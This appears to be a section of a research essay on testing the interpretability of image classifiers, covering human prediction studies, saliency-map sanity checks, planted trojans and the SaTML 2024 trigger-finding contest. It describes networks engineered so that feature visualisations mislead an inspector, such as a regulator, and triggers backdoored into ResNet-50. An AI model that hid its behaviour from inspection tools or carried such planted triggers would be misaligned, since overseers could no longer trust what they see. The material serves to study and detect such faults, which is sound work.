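Nine models are a small sample, but testing people is expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that covering all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. In 2024, part of the team replaced the participants with a program. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, used an existing model of how similar two images look to people. For each unit, the program compares the two test photographs,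 $q^+$ and $q^-$, with the strongly activating references $E^+$ and the weakly activating ones $E^-$. If $s(q,E)$ is the average similarity of a photograph to a set of references, the estimated probability of a right answer is

$$p=\sigma\Big(\alpha\big[s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^+,E^-)-s(q^-,E^+)+s(q^-,E^-)\big]\Big).$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and $\alpha$ is a constant chosen to match the range of human scores. The unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 pairs of photographs.

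The program's scores correlated with human accuracy at 0.98 for whole models and 0.80 for individual units. The team estimated that chance variation in the human scores would limit the second correlation to about 0.82, so 0.80 is close to the maximum. They also tested the program's predictions on new units. They chose the 42 units it rated easiest and the 42 it rated hardest in each of two networks, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and tested 236 people on them. People did best on the units rated easy and worst on those rated hard, with randomly chosen units in between.

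The team used this program to score more than 70 million units in 835 models. More accurate models tended to have less readable units, and the units within a single model also tended to become less readable as its accuracy rose during training. These results support the suspicion that networks have become harder to read as they have improved.

The program only measures which pictures look alike, without access to the network's weights or any hypothesis about what a unit detects. If that is enough to reproduce people's scores almost perfectly, people may also be doing little more than comparing pictures. The score would then mainly measure how much the photographs that activate a unit resemble one another. That resemblance is necessary for a simple description of the unit, but it doesn't show that anyone has found the right description.

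*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) continues in this direction with computed measures of how clearly a feature's examples share a theme and whether they contain several distinct meanings. Its user studies checked these measures against people's perception. Such measures could help researchers find units worth studying, but like the similarity program, they evaluate the examples, not a person's ability to predict what the network will do with a new image.

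### The case for feature visualisation

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert didn't intend synthetic images to be used without photographs. The 2021 experiment tested the combination in a condition with five photographs and four synthetic images. Participants who saw both did no better than those who saw only one kind. So the combination doesn't seem to help people much when they look at the images only briefly, as they did in this experiment, where average answer times were roughly four to nine seconds.

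Researchers use the images differently from participants in the prediction experiments. Cammarata and his co-authors used synthetic images of curves only as the starting point for a much longer study of the units and their weights. None of the prediction experiments let participants see a unit's weights, find out what its inputs responded to, or try an image of their own. The experiments are therefore good evidence about what people learn from the images alone, but not about the value of circuit analysis.

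However, the team spent months on ten curve detectors, and GoogLeNet has about 7,000 units. If this defence is right and the images become reliable only after such careful work, they can help explain chosen parts of a network, but browsing through them won't make the whole network transparent.

Another reply is that better methods may succeed where the older ones failed. MACO is some evidence for this, at least on output units. Zimmermann and colleagues accepted in 2023 that networks might already be interpretable with methods not yet discovered, but pointed out that they had used the two best and most widely used methods of the time and found no improvement with scale.

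Single units may also be the wrong thing to test. If features are in superposition, a channel could score poorly because it mixes several readable features, rather than because the network has none. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledged that their experiments assume features line up with single units. Participants scored above chance, so the assumption can't be entirely wrong, but directions found by a sparse autoencoder might score much higher. The automated score can handle any combination of units, so this would be fairly easy to investigate. Testing people would still be worthwhile, preferably with covered patches or less extreme photographs, since those tasks are harder to solve by comparing pictures.

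### Predicting a unit and predicting a decision

Even perfect scores in most of these experiments would show only that people can predict single units. A user of a classifier usually wants to know what label it will give an image and why. To work that out from the units, the user would also need to know which units matter for that image and how the later layers combine them.

Small errors can also add up, so people who judge single units accurately won't necessarily predict a network's decisions accurately. If a prediction depends on five units, and someone judges each one correctly 82% of the time, independently of the others, they will be right about all five only 37% of the time. With 92% accuracy per unit, the figure is 66%. Some of these mistakes may not matter in a real network, since a wrong belief about one unit needn't change the predicted label.

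Fel and colleagues came closer to testing whether people can predict a network's decisions, because their output units are the class scores. But the network's label depends on which score is highest, so a score can change without changing the label. Suppose an image has a broccoli score of 12 and every other class scores 5 or less. If one patch lowers the broccoli score to 9 and another lowers it to 11, a participant who picks the first patch as more harmful answers correctly in the experiment, but the network predicts broccoli in both cases.

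Kuwajima and colleagues' question about labels concerns the step from features to a decision, and researchers could turn it into a prediction task. Workers would see the descriptions of the active channels and choose which of the 32 classes the network had predicted. Random guessing would be right about 3% of the time. The researchers would have to select the channels without using the predicted class, because otherwise the selection would reveal part of the answer.

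Other researchers have tested whether explanations help people predict a network's final decisions, mostly using explanations that don't involve its internal features. Borowski and colleagues reviewed these studies in 2020 and found that slightly more reported a benefit than reported inconclusive or negative results. So there was no strong reason to assume that a helpful-looking explanation would improve people's predictions.

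A method can also predict a network's outputs well without anyone understanding its units, as COAR does for networks with some of their filters removed. Accurate prediction is therefore not enough for transparency, although an account of the mechanism that didn't improve anyone's predictions would be hard to take seriously.

In practice, it may matter more whether an explanation helps people correct a network than whether it helps them predict it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* proposes measuring correction in the same way as prediction, by comparing how often people fix an error with and without the explanation. This is hard to test on ordinary networks because nobody has a complete list of their errors, so some researchers have planted faults and asked people to find them.

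## Testing against known answers: misleading pictures and planted faults

When researchers plant a fault, they know the right answer in advance, so they can tell a correct explanation from one that merely looks convincing. In a simpler test of this kind, which needs no participants, they change a network so drastically that any correct explanation would have to change too, then check whether the explanation being tested does.

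### Sanity checks for saliency maps

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran this test on saliency maps, which mark the important pixels in a single image. They had noticed that some of these maps look strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a standard filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector doesn't use a trained network, so its output can't explain one. But it outlines the object in the photograph, which is roughly what people expect an explanation to look like.

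In the randomised-weight test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, working backwards from the output layer, and compared each new map with the original. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a successor of InceptionV1. In the randomised-label test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images. If its maps look like those of a properly trained network, the maps can't explain how the proper network gets from images to labels.

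| Method | How it makes the map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Uses each pixel's coefficient | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | Adds up the last convolutional layer's channels, weighted by their average effect on the class score | Passed |
| Guided backpropagation | Works out the gradient but drops negative values at each ReLU | Failed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps | Failed |
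| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Multiply each pixel's coefficient, or an average of its coefficients, by its value | Mixed |

Guided backpropagation gave the same maps no matter how many layers were random. Its maps changed when the labels were shuffled, but they still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant.

The four-pixel network shows how a mixed result can arise. For the row 1, 3, 2, 0, the pixel contributions were −2, 9, 0 and 0. Replacing the output weights of 2 and 1 with the random values −1 and −3 changes the contributions to 1, −12, 0 and 0, and lowers the score from 7 to −11. A map with signs shows the change, but a map of absolute values still has a faint first pixel, a bright second one and two blank ones. In Inception v3, too, randomising the top layers scrambled the signs almost immediately, while the outline of the bird in the photograph remained visible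 much longer.

### Objections to the sanity checks

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, noticed that the randomised-weight test conflicts with another test. They replaced parts of images with a blurred copy and checked whether the parts that a map ranked highest affected the prediction most. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than the gradient on this test, although they do worse on the randomised-weight test. Several of these researchers helped develop LRP, so they had a stake in the answer, but their two explanations for the conflict are convincing.

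One is that noise passes the test. A common measure of how similar two maps $A$ and $B$ are includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. The test treats low similarity as a pass, so a method that returned random dots would do extremely well. Gradients in ReLU networks are noisy, which may be part of the reason they pass.

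The other explanation is that randomising the top layers leaves the lower layers intact. In the four-pixel network, the third pixel's effects on two neighbouring falls cancel before they reach the output layer. Its contribution is therefore zero for both sets of output weights, and a correct map has to leave it blank both times. When Binder and colleagues randomised the later layers of VGG-16, they found a similar pattern, in which uniform areas such as a lake or grass stayed irrelevant. ResNets also pass activations around each layer, so when the team randomised a single layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores still correlated with the original ones. A correct map shouldn't change much in that case.

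The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes images that contain two objects, only one of which determines the label, so the right answer is known. Guided backpropagation and the ordinary gradient both passed this version of the test.

These objections make the randomised-weight test a poor way to rank methods, and passing it is only weak evidence that a map is right. They don't affect the 2018 paper's main lesson, that people can't tell from a map's appearance whether it depends on what the network has learned.

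### Networks built to produce misleading visualisations

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) asked whether feature visualisations can mislead in the same way as saliency maps. They began by building networks whose feature visualisations mislead in this way.

Suppose unit $F$ responds to feathers and unit $D$ to donuts. Geirhos and colleagues add a small classifier $E$ that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. It is easy to train, because an image that begins as random noise never looks much like a photograph. They then wire up a new unit $A$, which in outline computes

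$$A=\max(0,\;D-kE)+\max\big(0,\;F-k(1-E)\big)$$

where $k$ is a very large number. For a photograph, $E$ is 1, so the first term is zero and $A$ equals $F$. For a synthetic image, the second term is zero and $A$ equals $D$. Anyone who visualises $A$ will therefore get a donut, although on photographs the unit responds only to feathers.

Geirhos and colleagues did this for every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1 and could replace each unit's visualisation with another unit's, or even with a picture of the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because the small classifier was right 99.5% of the time.

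Their other construction needs no classifier. Synthetic images activate units far more strongly than photographs do, so one can add a component that stays at zero until the activation exceeds anything a photograph produces. With such components, all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 had almost the same visualisation, and accuracy didn't change.

Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a company that hides part of its model's behaviour from a regulator, though they accept that this may rarely be realistic. A regulator who also looked at the photographs that activate unit $A$ would see feathers and know that something was wrong. But Geirhos and colleagues cite later work in which researchers manipulated the strongly activating photographs too.

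### Photographs and visualisations in an ordinary network

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether visualisations mislead in a network that nobody has tampered with, which an engineered circuit can't show. They synthesised images for InceptionV1's output units, whose meaning is known, and ran them through the unmodified network. In each layer, they measured how well the activations correlated with those for photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

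In roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, the similarity was close to 0, meaning that the activations from a synthetic cat image resembled those from a cat photograph no more than the activations from a pizza photograph would. Similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images.

This seems too strong. The correlation covers every unit in a layer, including many unrelated to cats. Two photographs of cats may activate similar units because they share indoor lighting, furniture and a blurred background, which a visualisation is supposed to leave out. The test also concerned output units, so it doesn't directly challenge the account of the curve detectors, which is based on more than synthetic images. Still, some of the middle layers contain units for textures and parts of objects, and a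 good visualisation of a cat should activate the units for fur and paws.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) guides the synthesis with statistics of the features in real images. This might reduce the gap. However, Geirhos and colleagues warn that passing their check would be necessary but not sufficient for trusting a method.

### What the extremes of a function leave open

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a theorem about whether better visualisations could solve the problem. They treat a unit as a function $f$ that assigns every possible image an activation between 0 and 1. An ideal visualisation shows the user the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with those two values. From these, the user tries to predict the activation for any other image, using any rule $D$.

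A user who always guesses the midpoint between the two activations is never wrong by more than half the range. According to the theorem, no rule can guarantee anything better for several large classes of function. For every function in the class there is another one, $f'$, with exactly the same visualisation and

$$\sup_x\,\lvert f'(x)-D(x)\rvert \;\ge\; \frac{f'_{max}-f'_{min}}{2}.$$

The left side is the rule's largest error on any image. The classes include all functions that neural networks compute, the functions learned by training a network to minimise its error on data, and piecewise linear functions, which include those that ReLU networks compute.

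To see why, suppose a unit has a single input, and its activation is lowest, at 0, when the input is 0 and highest, at 1, when the input is 1. One such unit might stay near 0 until the input reaches 0.9 and then rise steeply. Another might rise almost to 1 by the time the input reaches 0.1 and then increase slowly. Both have the same visualisation, but at an input of 0.5 the first unit's activation is close to 0 and the second's is close to 1.

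Knowing that the unit is linear doesn't help unless it has only one input. The functions $0.9x_1+0.1x_2$ and $0.1x_1+0.9x_2$ are both lowest at (0, 0) and highest at (1, 1). At (1, 0) their values are 0.9 and 0.1, so a user who sees only the extremes can't tell whether the activation there is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Anyone who can see the weights will understand either function immediately, so the theorem limits what one can learn from the extremes alone but doesn't show that a network is impossible to understand.

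The theorem also leaves much open about any particular trained network. It proves that a misleading alternative exists for every unit, but it doesn't show whether real networks contain such units or how common they are. It concerns guarantees that hold for every possible image, including noise, whereas a user may only care about photographs. The success of Borowski and colleagues' participants with synthetic images is compatible with the theorem, which rules out only a guarantee of success.

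Knowing more about the network can also restore a guarantee. If users know that a unit's activation changes slowly enough as the image changes, they can at least tell whether it will be nearer the maximum or the minimum. Geirhos and colleagues suggest building networks with such known structure. For existing networks, they recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses and other methods to confirm them.

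### Looking for a shortcut that nobody has mentioned

A more practical test is whether an explanation reveals that a network relies on the wrong thing. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to rely on shortcuts. In a set of hand X-rays, they pasted a hospital tag onto every image of a child who had not reached puberty, so a network estimating bone age could recognise this group from the tag. Two other shortcuts were a pattern of stripes and a blurred background.

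They counted a network as faulty if adding the signal to other images changed the prediction to the associated class more than 85% of the time. In a normal network the figure had to be below 10%. They used a small convolutional network and a ResNet-50, and tested three kinds of explanation:

- saliency maps
- concept activation, which finds the direction in a layer's activations that corresponds to a concept supplied by the user and measures how strongly the class score depends on it
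- a ranking of the training images that most influenced a prediction

When the researchers knew which signal to look for, saliency maps and concept activation could detect the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blur. The saliency maps also marked the tag as important in networks that didn't use it. When the researchers had only images without the signal, none of the methods reliably distinguished a faulty network from a normal one.

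This last failure may not be a flaw in the explanation. If an X-ray has no tag, a faulty network has to base its prediction on the bones, so a correct map would show bones. But someone who doesn't suspect the tag has no reason to look at a tagged image.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They warned only one of two groups about possible shortcuts. No type of explanation helped the unwarned group recognise the faulty classifiers. In the warned group, only concept activation helped, and only for visible signals. Concept activation is the method that uses the network's internal features, so the result is mildly encouraging for feature analysis. But users have to name the concept first, so the method helps them check for a shortcut they already suspect.

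*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It proposes a measure that applies to every type of explanation and argues that some types may be effective even when the shortcut is unknown.

### Planting triggers in an image classifier

Feature visualisation has an advantage here because it doesn't depend on having the right images. If a network has learned that a tag indicates a class, an image synthesised for that class might contain the tag. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* by planting 12 trojans (hidden associations between a trigger in the image and a wrong label) in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

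| Type of trojan | Example | How often the four triggers worked |
|---|---|---|
| Patch inserted into the image | A smiley emoji makes the network predict "bullfrog" | 92% to 98% |
| Style applied to the whole image | A jaguar pattern makes it predict "vizsla", a dog breed | 82% to 100% |
| Object already in the photograph | A fork makes it predict "cicada" | 31% to 43% |

To plant the faults, Casper and colleagues altered and relabelled about one in 3,000 training images for each patch or style. For the objects, they only changed labels. They then trained the network for two more rounds. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell by 2.9 percentage points, so one could tell little about what was wrong from an overall test score.

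They first tested 16 saliency methods on images that already contained a patch, checking whether the maps marked it. Most of the methods barely beat a simple edge detector, if at all.

They then tested nine methods that synthesise or assemble images, including two of their own. For each trojan, participants saw ten pictures from one method and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. A different group of 100 people saw each method's pictures, and another 100 saw the pictures from all nine.

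People averaged 49% with the best single method. Feature visualisation in spatial frequencies, the approach of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, was among the least successful, and Casper and colleagues saw no compelling evidence that it worked. A version that generates the image with a small auxiliary network was among the best when they applied it to the output unit. Several of the other leading methods came from research on adversarial attacks and searched for patches that make the network misclassify an image. Showing people the pictures from all nine methods gave the highest average, but the advantage wasn't statistically significant. None of the methods helped with style triggers.

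Visualising units inside the network was less effective than visualising the output unit. This is the most relevant result for judging the value of studying internal features. To choose the internal units, Casper and colleagues doubled the activation of each unit in the second-to-last layer and took the ten that most raised the score of the trojan's class. They suggest that several units together represent a trigger, and that the chosen units also respond to many unrelated things. We would expect this if features are in superposition, so it might be worth repeating the test with sparse autoencoder features.

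In some ways the task was easier than finding a real fault. The researchers applied each method to the correct class out of a thousand, and the right answer was always on the list. Networks also tend to learn planted triggers unusually strongly. But participants saw only ten pictures and could not test their guesses on the network.

### The 2024 competition

Casper and colleagues had also planted four secret triggers, which became part of a public contest described in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024). One challenge was to beat the 49% record on the 12 known trojans, and a team led by Yun did so with an improved version of one of the attack methods. The other was to discover the secret triggers by any means, and five entries contained guesses.

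| Secret trigger | Wrong label | How often the trigger worked | Entries that found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon | Lawn mower | 24.2% | 5 of 5 |
| Carrot | Drum | 32.2% | 3 of 5 |
| Chair | Coho salmon | 17.6% | 4 of 5 |
| Potted plant | Punching bag | 40.0% | 3 of 5 |

Finding the triggers this way is much more impressive than choosing from eight options, because the teams had to name the object themselves. The chair was one of the easier triggers to find, even though it worked less often than any other.

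Two entries found all four planted faults. Yun's team trained an image generator to produce patches that cause the wrong label. The other entry, TextCAVs, uses a model trained on captioned pictures to turn a word into a direction in the classifier's activations, then measures how strongly the class score depends on that direction. It can therefore test a long list of words without any example images, which partly solves the problem concept activation had with unknown shortcuts.

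Both of these teams compared the faulty network with a clean one. TextCAVs, for example, looked for words that affected the faulty network's "drum" score but not the clean network's. The comparison is legitimate when someone suspects that an otherwise familiar network has been tampered with. It wouldn't help with a fault that every network trained on the same data learns, because no clean copy would exist.

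Across the 2023 study and the competition, people found each of the patch and object triggers with the help of at least one method, but they still could not find the style triggers. A style such as a jaguar pattern spread over a whole picture may be hard to synthesise, or participants may not recognise it when they see it.

### A fault in real training data

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a fault that nobody had planted. A classifier trained on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs was good at recognising horses, but LRP assigned much of the relevance in some horse pictures to a small tag in the lower left corner naming the photograph's source. Nobody had noticed that about a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag.

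The researchers confirmed the explanation by changing the images. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the "horse" prediction, and pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

The classifier was an older type based on Fisher vectors, which summarise statistics of small image patches, although people often cite this case as a fault in a neural network. Lapuschkin and colleagues also trained a deep neural network on the same photographs. Its maps highlighted the horse and rider, and removing the tag barely changed its predictions.

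The deep network had a different fault. It accepted only square images, so the researchers filled in the borders of photographs that weren't square. In aeroplane photographs these borders were mostly plain blue, and the network used them to recognise aeroplanes. When the researchers filled in the borders differently, its output changed considerably. They had missed this when they inspected the maps by eye, and found it only after a program grouped maps with similar patterns.

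These discoveries show that saliency maps can reveal an unknown fault, despite the poor results in the planted-fault studies. The tag and the borders were both visible in the available images, so the maps could mark them. Someone still had to find the right maps, by eye or with a program, and then test the suspicion on altered images.

### The complaint about missing tests

In a 2022 survey of research on the inner structure of neural networks, Räuker and colleagues argued that the lack of benchmarks was one of the field's main problems. Casper and colleagues agreed, and added that comparatively few studies had used interpretability tools to find faults nobody knew about. Two of them, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, had also worked on the survey, and their trojans were partly an attempt to supply the missing benchmarks.

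One reply is that interpretability tools have a better record than the complaint implies. The competition report itself lists several studies, starting with one by Carter and colleagues in 2019, that used such tools to find new combinations of features that fool a network. Someone who can use knowledge of a network's features to construct a new failure has understood something about the network that a test set wouldn't reveal.

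The benchmarks can also be taken too seriously. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how much failing on their trojans counts against a method. Rebuilding curve detectors by hand tested whether someone understood how they combine lines, which an eight-option question about a trigger doesn't do.

More tests for vision models have appeared since 2025, although not all of them involve a known answer. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how well people can predict and describe features in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 saliency methods on eight networks in *Does Explainability Transfer?* and found that a method's rank on convolutional networks often didn't carry over to transformers. Grad-CAM and a related method scored best on convolutional networks when maps were checked against a box around the object,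 but checking them against the object's exact outline showed that the box test had mostly been too easy. Both tests assume that the network should be using the object, so a correct map of the aeroplane fault would fail them because it would mark the border.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark with known answers. It consists of 130 image recognisers with 18 types of planted dependence, such as a vase detector whose score falls when there are no flowers. Li and colleagues used it to test an agent built on a language model. The agent forms a hypothesis, generates or edits images to test it, and starts again if the recogniser's scores don't match its predictions. Its explanations improved as it repeated this process. It also found that YOLOv8, an existing object detector, relies on crosswalks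 to detect pedestrians.

The agent finds these faults without examining units or weights. Examining them wouldn't help on this benchmark, because the dependence was planted outside the weights, in a simple rule that lowers the vase score when a second detector finds no flowers. Testing a method that studies internal features would require faults that a network has learned, like Casper's trojans. To show an advantage, the method would have to find them more reliably or efficiently than an agent that only experiments with images.
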